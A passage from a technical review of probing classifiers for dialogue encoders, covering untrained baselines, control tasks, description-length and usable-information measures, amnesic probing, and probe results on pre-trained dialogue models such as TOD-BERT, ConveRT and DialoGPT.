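Zhang and Bowman suggested that, given enough examples, the probe identifies the neighbouring words from the untrained network's state and memorises which labels go with which combinations. In a direct test, the untrained LSTMs beat every trained one at identifying neighbouring words. The dialogue probes had about 57,000 training histories, which may have been enough for them to learn which words go with which topic. With a few hundred histories, the untrained Transformer might no longer outscore the trained one.

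Parthasarathi and colleagues cite a parallel result from a car-racing game. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2019), in *Reproducing "World Models"*, trained a controller that received a compressed image and the state of a recurrent network. It scored 870 with an untrained recurrent network and 860 with a trained one, both with a spread of 120. In the original experiments, a controller without a recurrent network had scored 632. *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019) reports about 901 on the same task with a feature extractor that had only random weights. A single image doesn't show the car's speed, but even a random recurrent state apparently carries that information. Speed can be inferred from the last few images, however, so the game doesn't show that a random LSTM can retain a price range the user mentioned fifty words earlier.

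### What training may have changed

A word count explains why the untrained Transformer scored high, but not why training lowered its scores. Training may have made the average less informative. The decoder never receives that average, so training doesn't reward keeping information in it that a probe can extract.

For example, a trained encoder might record price in one number of each word's state, with +1 for cheap and −1 for expensive. If a user asks for a cheap hotel and an expensive restaurant, that number is +1 at "hotel" and −1 at "restaurant". If the user asks for an expensive hotel and a cheap restaurant, the values are reversed. The average is the same for both requests, but a decoder that attends to "hotel" can tell them apart.

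The 2023 experiments of Li and colleagues give this idea modest support. For their small Transformer, replacing the ordinary probe on averaged vectors with one that could attend to individual words raised encoder-state scores by an average of 7.2 points over seven tasks and word-embedding scores by 4.9. Averaging therefore seems to have hidden slightly more in the encoder states. But the 2.3-point difference is small next to the dialogue Transformer's loss of 48.6 points on the current topic, and using the more elaborate probe also involved retraining the decoder.

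Saleh and colleagues' results suggest that averaging is not the whole explanation. Their probes received averaged states from both the Transformer and the LSTM with attention (plus the LSTM's last cell state), yet the Transformer scored 7.1 points lower in the small models and 9.0 points lower in the large ones.

The trained Transformer may have scored lower because its states vary a lot in a few directions and very little in those that carry the topic, which would slow down fitting the logistic regression probe. The wide range of the states may also have kept the probe from reaching a good fit, but it can't explain the drop, since the untrained states had an even wider range and higher scores.

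The large gap between the two probes' scores on the trained Transformer fits this idea, because the gap was absent before training. On the untrained states, logistic regression scored 80.1 on the current topic and the neural network scored 80.3, so training seems to have made the states harder to fit.

In the preprint, Parthasarathi and colleagues report that the neural network probe showed the same overall trend as logistic regression. This makes it less likely that the trained Transformer holds the missing information in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. The averaging explanation is unaffected, because both probes received the same average. Poor fitting also remains possible, since uneven ranges can slow down a neural network too.

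The Transformer had nearly 4,900 parameters per training conversation, compared with about 1,300 for the LSTM, so it may have memorised surface patterns that help it predict words. The other training settings also suited the LSTMs better. All models used a learning rate, the step size for adjusting weights, of 0.004, whereas Vaswani and colleagues had raised theirs gradually to a peak of about 0.0007. A rate nearly six times as high can easily damage a Transformer's encoder. Still, this Transformer had by far the best BLEU score, so its training can't have failed completely.

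### Experiments that would separate the causes

The explanations make different predictions, and several of the tests need only new probes on saved encoders.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different pooling raises the untrained Transformer's scores | Use the average and the last state for every architecture | An averaged untrained LSTM comes close to the untrained Transformer |
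| The average hides what the trained decoder can select | Probe the states of individual words, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each | The trained Transformer recovers most of its loss |
| Uneven ranges prevent a good fit | Rescale each input number to mean 0 and variance 1, and allow more iterations | The trained Transformer's scores rise and the two probes agree |
| The probe memorises word combinations | Train it on 1% of the histories | The untrained Transformer loses its lead |
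| The Transformer overfitted or had too high a learning rate | Train smaller models and lower the rate | The drop during training shrinks or disappears |
| Attention needs more data to form general categories | Train on far more conversations | The gap closes even with equal pooling and rescaled inputs |

The last two experiments need the most resources. Their predictions overlap because more conversations would also reduce overfitting, so researchers would have to vary model size and the amount of data separately.

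Padding, the empty positions added to shorter texts so that a model can process several at once, can also distort pooling over words. Wieting and Kiela found that taking the maximum over padded positions changed some sentence vectors. In one sentiment dataset, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those belonged to the same class. A probe could then get some answers right because of how the software had grouped the sentences.

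### Persona keywords and the 50% threshold

The persona probe predicted "yes" or "no" separately for each of 3,754 keywords, and by default a logistic regression predicts "yes" only above a probability of 50%. For a rare keyword, useful evidence can raise the predicted probability without ever bringing it to that threshold.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 histories belong to speakers whose persona includes "ski", and that the encoder state shows only whether winter holidays have come up. They came up in 8 of those 10 histories and in 32 of the other 990.

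| | "Ski" in persona | "Ski" not in persona | Probability of "ski" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter holidays mentioned | 8 | 32 | 8/40 = 20% |
| Not mentioned | 2 | 958 | 2/960 ≈ 0.2% |

A well-calibrated probe never predicts "ski", because the 20% probability it assigns is below the threshold. It finds none of the ten cases, so its F1 score is 0. With a threshold of 10%, it would predict "ski" for 40 histories and be right about 8 of them. Precision would be 20%, recall 80% and F1 32.

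The probe ranks histories well at either threshold. Given one history with "ski" and one without, it gives the first a higher probability about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which is called the area under the ROC curve.

The keywords in PersonaChat are probably rarer than in this example. If a persona has about 20 of them, each keyword occurs in only about six of the 1,155 personas on average. Zhang and colleagues also reserved for validation 100 personas that don't occur in the training conversations, so the probe can't match a few hints to a persona from training and fill in the rest. Values in MultiWOZ are often rare too, but the user normally has to state them, whereas a persona fact may never come up in the conversation.

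The untrained Transformer's score of 2.4 fits this explanation. If its average works as a word count, a keyword the speaker uses can sometimes push the probability over 50%, but vaguer hints can't.

The neural-network probe reached at most 1.4, which makes it less likely that a simple nonlinear rule would have recovered the persona. Rare labels could still explain the low scores, because this probe had the same rare labels and presumably used the same threshold.

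A ranking measure would be a better test of whether the encoders lost the persona. For each history, a researcher could take the ten keywords with the highest probabilities and count how many belong to the persona. Random choices would get about 0.05 right on average. Always choosing the ten most common keywords would do better, so an encoder would have to beat that score. If it didn't, the researcher could give the same test to a classifier that reads the full text. If that classifier succeeded, the result would point to a loss in the encoder or the pooling. Otherwise, the conversations may rarely reveal these keywords.

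## Checks on what a probe score means, 2018 to 2022

Researchers outside dialogue had already found that untrained encoders can score well on probes, and in 2018 Zhang and Bowman were among the first to use such encoders as a standard comparison. Over the next four years, researchers also asked whether a good score comes from the probe instead of the encoder, what it means for a state to "encode" a property, and whether the model uses what the probe finds. Most of their evidence concerns the grammar of single words and sentences, so applying it to conversation histories takes some work.

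### A probe can learn the task itself

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it may memorise which label goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can do this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 labels at random. If "run" gets the adjective label, it keeps that label in every training and test sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It cannot learn labels for words that never occur in the training sentences, which limits the best possible score.

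Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a pre-trained LSTM language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence it appears in.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
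| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real labels and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 93.0 on random behaviour and 92.3 on real grammar.

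Selectivity can also change a comparison between encoders. The linear probe scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which raises the probe's score without showing that the layer represents grammar better. On an untrained LSTM placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored 96.3, close to its score on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

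Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its score as well as the score itself. Suppose two people both have the encoder states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With K equally likely labels, each one takes log₂ K bits, which is 3 bits for the eight topic labels in MultiWOZ. If both people had a probe that gave the right topic a probability of 0.9, each label would take only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed for the receiver to obtain it.

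One solution is to send the labels in portions. The first portion costs the full price. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next portion, and they repeat this until they reach the end. The total length of this "online" code is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | states)

where t₁ is the size of the first portion, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the labels y inside the brackets are those of the next portion. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code, because most of its labels travel at the reduced price.

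Their alternative, the variational code, includes the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that both people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far training had to move the weights, and the second is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the weights. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo. Each cell below gives the figure for real part-of-speech labels, then the figure for random labels, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

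| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took over 60% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels for all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy did. In a second part-of-speech experiment, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8 with trained weights and 95.7 with random ones, but the online code was 53% longer for the random weights.

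Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to control tasks. They argued that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so researchers have no reason to penalise a probe for it. They also pointed out that the random labels remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best possible solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unknown words.

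Another objection is that a random labelling may already be recoverable from the states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that this probe learns little by itself. If a state identifies the word, a probe can recover any labelling of words from it, so low selectivity may reflect the state as much as the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone is easy to game.

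Researchers have continued to use control tasks despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to part-of-speech probes, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

### A control task for slots

Belinkov (2021) noted in the review *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Dialogue has the same difficulty. If a control task gave every distinct message a random set of slots, no probe could do better than chance on new conversations, because few messages occur twice. Every probe would then appear highly selective.

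For RecentSlots, the task of naming the slots in the user's latest message, the values are a better unit because they recur. A researcher could draw one of the 37 slots at random for each of the 1,060 values, with common slots drawn more often, and then relabel every message according to the values it contains. An invented draw might look like this:

| Value | Real slot | Slot in the control task |
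|---|---|---|
| cheap | price range of a hotel or restaurant | taxi destination |
| moderate | price range of a hotel or restaurant | hotel parking |
| expensive | price range of a hotel or restaurant | train day |
| Friday | day of a hotel stay, restaurant booking or train journey | hotel area |

The researcher would train the same probe with the same settings on both sets of labels and subtract the control F1 score from the real one. A probe that memorises values one by one could do well on both. If the encoder's representations of "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive" have something in common, that helps only with the real slots. However, the ambiguity problem returns, because labelling "cheap" correctly also requires information about whether the user is talking about a hotel or a restaurant, which the control task never requires. A good encoder could therefore get a misleadingly low selectivity.

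A probe could also use the turn number as a shortcut, since people tend to ask for a taxi late in a conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in states taken from successive points of a model's reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For RecentSlots, the equivalent control would shuffle the slot labels among histories with the same number of utterances.

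This problem affects the MultiWOZ rankings of Parthasarathi and colleagues, whose main scores seem to come from a neural-network probe without a control task. Their encoders may score differently on topics and slots partly because the probe can recognise individual words more easily in some encoders' states than in others.

### What it means for a state to encode something

Pimentel and colleagues preferred the most accurate probe, however complex, because of how they defined the aim of probing. They took it to be an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a state R,

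I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the state and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, namely H(T) minus the probe's average negative log probability for the correct label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to restrict it.

The same definition leads to an awkward result. Let X be the text of the conversation history. The information that text and state together give about the label can be split in two ways:

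I(T; X, R) = I(T; X) + I(T; R | X) = I(T; R) + I(T; X | R)

A frozen encoder computes R from X, so anyone who has the text learns nothing more from the state, and I(T; R | X) is zero. The term I(T; X | R) cannot be negative. It follows that

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

This is the data-processing inequality. If every history also gets its own distinct state, one can in principle recover the text from the state, so the two contain the same information. Pimentel and colleagues consider distinct states a mild assumption, since a vector of real numbers has far more possible values than there are texts. Even an untrained encoder can meet it. In this sense, the trained LSTM, the untrained Transformer and the last 100 tokens of the conversation may all contain the same information about whether the user wants a cheap hotel.

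Their experiments in eleven languages used the strongest probes they could train to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For part-of-speech labels, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five languages, and its largest gain was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean. For grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all eleven, but by 12.2% at most. In Turkish, BERT's part-of-speech estimate was 4.2% lower than fastText's. The true difference can't be negative, because the word can also be recovered from BERT's vector, so this gap must come from imperfect probes.

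Pimentel and colleagues presented their comparison with word vectors as a better control than random labels. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later showed the two criteria to be almost equivalent, in theory and in practice. The disagreement was more about what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study ease of extraction, but they left it to others to define.

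A suitable definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty is then the best that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(T | R)

Usable information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), the best score without the state minus the best score with it. If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, an encoder can turn "something that won't cost too much" into a state from which a linear probe can recover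 the price range.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew the opposite lesson from Pimentel and colleagues' proof. If mutual information makes every encoder look alike, then mutual information is not what probes should estimate. They also corrected the usual way of comparing a state with a simpler baseline, such as word embeddings. Subtracting one score from the other penalises a state for lacking something the baseline already supplies. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline B and calculates

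score(B and state together) − score(B alone)

In ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech labels in the first LSTM layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word embeddings still held. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that was absent from the word embeddings lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

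Saleh and colleagues reported the scores needed for a rough version of this test in 2020, when they trained probes for dialogue models on the word embeddings, the encoder state, or both. The table shows the differences in average accuracy across their eight tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Encoder state minus word embeddings | Both minus word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | −6.1 | −1.4 |
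| Small LSTM with attention | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Small Transformer | −14.0 | −0.4 |
| Large LSTM | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Large LSTM with attention | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Large Transformer | −9.3 | +1.4 |

The large Transformer's encoder state scored 9.3 points below its word embeddings, yet adding that state to the embeddings raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Accuracy rose for four of the six encoders. It fell for the other two, probably because the probe was harder to fit to the longer input. The gains are small, though, and the calculation uses accuracy instead of the log probabilities that the theory requires.

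A conditional gain is also hard to compare between datasets. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained Transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the kind of data they received. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. But the most any state could have added (the distance from floor to ceiling) also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the models still recovered about 95% of it. A smaller gain on PersonaChat than on MultiWOZ could likewise mean PersonaChat's conversations reveal less. Usable information has otherwise held up well, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on both its basic and conditional versions.

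This changes the meaning of the claims that dialogue encoders lose information contained in the word embeddings and that recurrent encoders "preserve" more than Transformers. The scores behind both claims measure how easily a particular probe can extract a property, so a low score doesn't establish that an encoder has discarded it.

### Information that is present but unused

A model may not use a property even when a probe can easily extract it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by making a property useless during training. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a second set on the same number of ordinary pairs.

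The probes recovered tense almost equally well after past-tense training and ordinary training. For a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states, accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pre-trained GloVe vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

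Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which a model judged whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the c from the trained LSTM's state with accuracy well above chance. The effect was weaker in models with fewer hidden units, which suggests that a large state has room for information the model does not need. They mention the dialogue study by Saleh and colleagues as an example of using probes to identify what models rely on.

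A more direct approach is to remove the property from the state and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used from every state. For a single direction w of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

They then trained another probe on the altered states and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. They measured how well BERT's output layer could still predict the words of the text from these states. Since deleting any directions might make prediction worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

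| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
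| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence that BERT uses what it encodes is most convincing for coarse part of speech, because removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage.

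A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases with over 83% accuracy, yet removing this information from BERT did not harm its word predictions. That result applies only to the final layer and to a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%, so the model may have used phrase ends slightly.

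Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model. Their six properties are too few to support this, and raw accuracy is a poor scale because always guessing the most common answer scores much higher for some properties than for others. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but it is only 7 points above what such guessing would score. Ranking the properties by their gain over guessing gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction when the property is removed. Even so, a property can be easy to extract and make little difference to the output, as with phrase boundaries.

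Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features of the model's main task even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features also help separate the examples closest to the boundary between the two answers. Deleting the probe's direction to remove the property then damages the task features too.

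Suppose that a state has two numbers. The first records whether the user has given a date, which the decoder needs for its reply, and the second records whether the user has given a price range. Users who give one often give the other, so the probe for price range learns the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8) where it should have learned (0, 1). Two users have both given a date, but only one has given a price range:

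- (1, 1) becomes (0.16, −0.12)
- (1, −1) becomes (1.12, −0.84)

The first number was 1 for both users, but it now depends on the price range. A decoder that never used the price range may therefore produce a worse reply for the first user, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the decoder had been using the price range.

Kumar and colleagues checked this with classifiers that could not have learned to use the property, because every training example had the same value for it. Removing the property should have left their accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy on artificial sentences eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Accuracy on pairs of real sentences, where the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", also fell to guessing whenever the property and the task were correlated. Accuracy on two collections of tweets fell below 60%. Stopping the removal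 early did not solve the problem, because it could leave the artificial-sentence classifier more dependent on the property than before. Kumar and colleagues recommend routinely testing any removal method on such classifiers.

Random deletion does not control for this fault, because the damage falls on the directions the task needs. Elazar and colleagues ran a further control in which they restored the removed property and retrained the model's output layer. Word prediction then reached 97.3% for coarse part of speech, but retraining may also have repaired unrelated damage. Cases where removal does no harm are safer evidence, although the method deletes only what a linear probe can find.

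Belinkov sees the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing, since researchers train the two separately and score the probe without considering the model's own task. The studies in the review give mixed results. Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to act on properties with short description lengths, while Tamkin and colleagues found that the features with high probe scores did not match those that mattered when they trained a model further. In 2026, Garg still lists information the model doesn't use among the reasons probe accuracy is inconclusive, and treats causal tests as a separate step that a better-calibrated score cannot replace.

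Finding information in a dialogue encoder's state does not establish that the model uses it, which limits any claim that the model understands or keeps track of the conversation. A probe could identify the current topic from the trained LSTM's state with a score of 89.0, but Parthasarathi and colleagues did not test whether changing that information would make the decoder produce a different reply.

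## Probing pre-trained dialogue models, 2020 to 2023

Most of the encoders probed so far had learned from about ten thousand conversations, but by 2020 researchers were often starting from a network already trained on a very large amount of text. The 2020 finding that word embeddings gave higher probe scores than encoder states mostly did not hold for these pre-trained networks. Rankings of the new models were less stable because they depended on how researchers read the states, and fine-tuning removed most of the differences.

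### Twelve frozen language models

*Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (Wu and Xiong, 2020) compares twelve pre-trained models with 11.7 to 124.6 million parameters, five of them trained on conversations.

| Training text | What the model learned to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| General text | fill in hidden words, or a related task | BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, two parts of ELECTRA |
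| General text | predict the next word | GPT-2 |
| Reddit | predict the next word | DialoGPT |
| Reddit | pick the right response | ConveRT |
| Nine task-oriented datasets | fill in hidden words | TOD-BERT-mlm |
| The same nine | fill in hidden words and pick the right response | TOD-BERT-jnt |
| The same nine | predict the next word | TOD-GPT2 |

Wu and Xiong gave each model single utterances, so their scores measure what a model encodes about one message, not about the whole history. For the BERT family, they used the final-layer state of a special first token, which BERT's designers intended as a summary of the input. GPT models have no such token, so they averaged the final-layer states across the words.

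The probe is one feed-forward layer, much like the logistic regression in earlier studies. Three of its four tasks use MultiWOZ and involve predicting the domain, 18 slots, and 13 dialogue acts, such as making a recommendation or confirming a booking. *TOD-BERT* (2020) describes how removing the domain from labels such as "taxi-inform" reduces the acts from 31 to 13. The fourth task is to identify which of 150 intents, if any, a single request expresses.

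ConveRT, TOD-BERT-jnt and TOD-GPT2 scored highest. Most models scored above 75 on dialogue acts, but all scored below 30 on slots. Wu and Xiong concluded that training on dialogue data helps, that learning to pick responses is especially useful, and that the models hold little information about slots.

The success of the two TOD models is hard to interpret because MultiWOZ is one of the nine datasets they were trained on. Its listed size of 10,420 conversations matches the training, validation and test sets combined. ConveRT is better evidence for response selection, since it was trained on Reddit.

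The low slot scores come from the clerk's responses, although the user supplies most of the details. They are also out of date as a description of language models. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, probed eight chat models on MultiWOZ at the last position before the model acts. Linear probes scored 75 to 81 on the slots the user had constrained and 93 to 98 on the domain. These models are far larger than those probed in 2020 and had the whole history as input, so this is not a repeat of the 2020 experiment.

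Some of the lowest scores in 2020 probably reflect the probe rather than the models. Wu and Xiong report that some of the weakest models, a group that includes RoBERTa, seemed to contain no useful information about intents or slots. Santra, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning for Conversational Data using Discourse Mutual Information Maximization*, trained a different classifier on frozen states to distinguish 77 banking intents. RoBERTa scored 72.8% and BERT 72.7%. Wu and Xiong had trained their single-layer probe with a learning rate of 0.00005, which may have been too low for states that differ only slightly from one message to the next.

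The final layer may also have been the wrong one to probe. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. In the language models, probing at a fixed point 60% of the way through the network achieved on average 86% of the gain available from searching for the best location. Their tasks were not specifically about dialogue, but a ranking based only on final layers could well change if other layers were probed.

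### Measuring clusters instead of training a classifier

Wu and Xiong's second method groups the states into K clusters by similarity and uses the true labels only afterwards, to measure how well the clusters match them. The main clustering algorithm, K-means, assigns each state to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

For a clustering A and a labelling B, the mutual information is

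MI(A, B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i, j) log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the share of utterances that are in cluster i and have label j. More clusters tend to raise this number even when they are random. Wu and Xiong therefore used adjusted normalized mutual information (ANMI), which subtracts the value expected by chance:

ANMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½[H(A) + H(B)] − E[MI])

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each grouping. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

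Suppose there are eight messages, four about hotels and four about taxis. K-means puts three hotel messages and one taxi message in the first cluster, and the reverse in the second. Using logarithms to base 2,

MI = 2 × 3/8 × log₂ 1.5 + 2 × 1/8 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.189

Both entropies are 1 bit. Random clusters of the same sizes would give an average MI of 0.115, so

ANMI = (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115) ≈ 0.083

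Six of the eight messages are grouped with others of the same kind, but the score is low because a match at least this good occurs fairly often by chance in such a small sample.

On the real data, TOD-BERT-jnt reached about 0.4 for the domain of user messages with 8 clusters. ConveRT scored above 0.7 for intents with 128 clusters, while all but three of the models stayed below 0.2. The average scores over all twelve models and seven values of K from 4 to 256 were 0.226 for dialogue acts, 0.193 for intents, 0.086 for domains and 0.077 for slots.

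Those averages are only roughly comparable, because the best possible score depends on K. If five equally common domains are spread over 256 clusters of equal size, perfectly pure clusters score at most about 0.45 before the adjustment for chance. Over the seven values of K, the limit averages about 0.67 for domains and 0.77 for 151 equally common intents, so the difference in limits explains only a small part of the gap between their scores. Slot scores are also lowered because Wu and Xiong treated every combination of slots as a separate label, so a message about food and one about food and price count as entirely different.

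### Where the two methods disagree

ConveRT and TOD-BERT-jnt scored near the top with both methods. The results differed most clearly for GPT-2 and DialoGPT, which had almost the worst ANMI scores but did quite well with the classifier.

This can happen when something other than the label accounts for most of the variation in the states. Suppose each state has two numbers. The first is +10 if the message contains a phone number or booking reference and −10 if it doesn't, and the second is +1 for hotels and −1 for taxis. With two clusters, K-means splits the messages by the first number, so the clusters don't separate the topics. A linear probe can give the first number zero weight and classify the topic perfectly from the second.

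One of the published GPT-2 clusters contains a booking reference, a train booking, a phone number, an address with a postcode and a price. A typical ConveRT cluster consists of failed restaurant and guest house bookings, expressed in different words.

Wu and Xiong suggest this explanation among others, including that the states may not have the shape the clustering algorithm assumes. They recommend using the classifier to choose a model that will later be trained on labelled data, and clustering to choose one for tasks without labels. This advice is sensible, but it implies that neither ranking depends only on how much the models encode.

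### Frozen states and fine-tuned models

Santra and colleagues compared frozen probing with fine-tuning, which also adjusts the model's own weights for the task. They called their models DMI, for discourse mutual information. "Mutual information" here refers to the training objective, not a probe. The objective rewards the encoder for giving a conversation and its real response a higher matching score than mismatched pairs.

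The table shows percent accuracy with frozen weights, then after fine-tuning. In the last task, the model has to tell suitable responses from unsuitable ones. The unsuitable responses are chosen at random for training, while the test uses misleading ones written by people.

| Model | Banking intents | Dialogue acts in phone calls | Suitable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.8 → 92.8 | 67.2 → 73.6 | 65.1 → 73.8 |
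| BERT | 72.7 → 92.3 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 65.3 → 67.7 |
| GPT-2 | 76.6 → 92.5 | 69.2 → 72.6 | 67.5 → 68.4 |
| DialoGPT | 53.0 → 92.6 | 65.1 → 73.5 | 70.6 → 64.1 |
| BlenderBot, small | 70.4 → 91.6 | 70.1 → 71.1 | 57.8 → 66.4 |
| DMI, largest | 91.4 → 93.9 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 79.2 → 81.7 |

Santra and colleagues tested eight existing models both frozen and fine-tuned. On banking intents, the frozen scores spanned 28.5 points and the fine-tuned scores only 3.6. DialoGPT rose from last to third with fine-tuning. On dialogue acts, the rank correlation between frozen and fine-tuned scores was about −0.3, and BlenderBot fell from first to last. The differences after fine-tuning were small, but the frozen scores did not predict which fine-tuned model would do best.

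The frozen scores support part of what Wu and Xiong concluded. The largest DMI model started from RoBERTa's weights, and training it to match responses to conversations raised its frozen score on banking intents by almost 19 points. But DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations, had lower frozen scores than GPT-2 on eight of the nine tasks. The training objective seems to matter more than whether the training data is dialogue.

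Fine-tuning doesn't measure what was in the state more accurately, however, because the network can learn the task during fine-tuning. In *Large-scale text pre-training helps with dialogue act recognition*, Noble and Maraev (2021) tested BERT on dialogue acts in the same phone calls, with a small recurrent network reading its utterance vectors in order. Frozen BERT scored 55.6% and fine-tuned BERT 76.6%. A BERT with random starting weights scored 73.8% after training on the task, so most of the fine-tuned model's score was available without pre-training.

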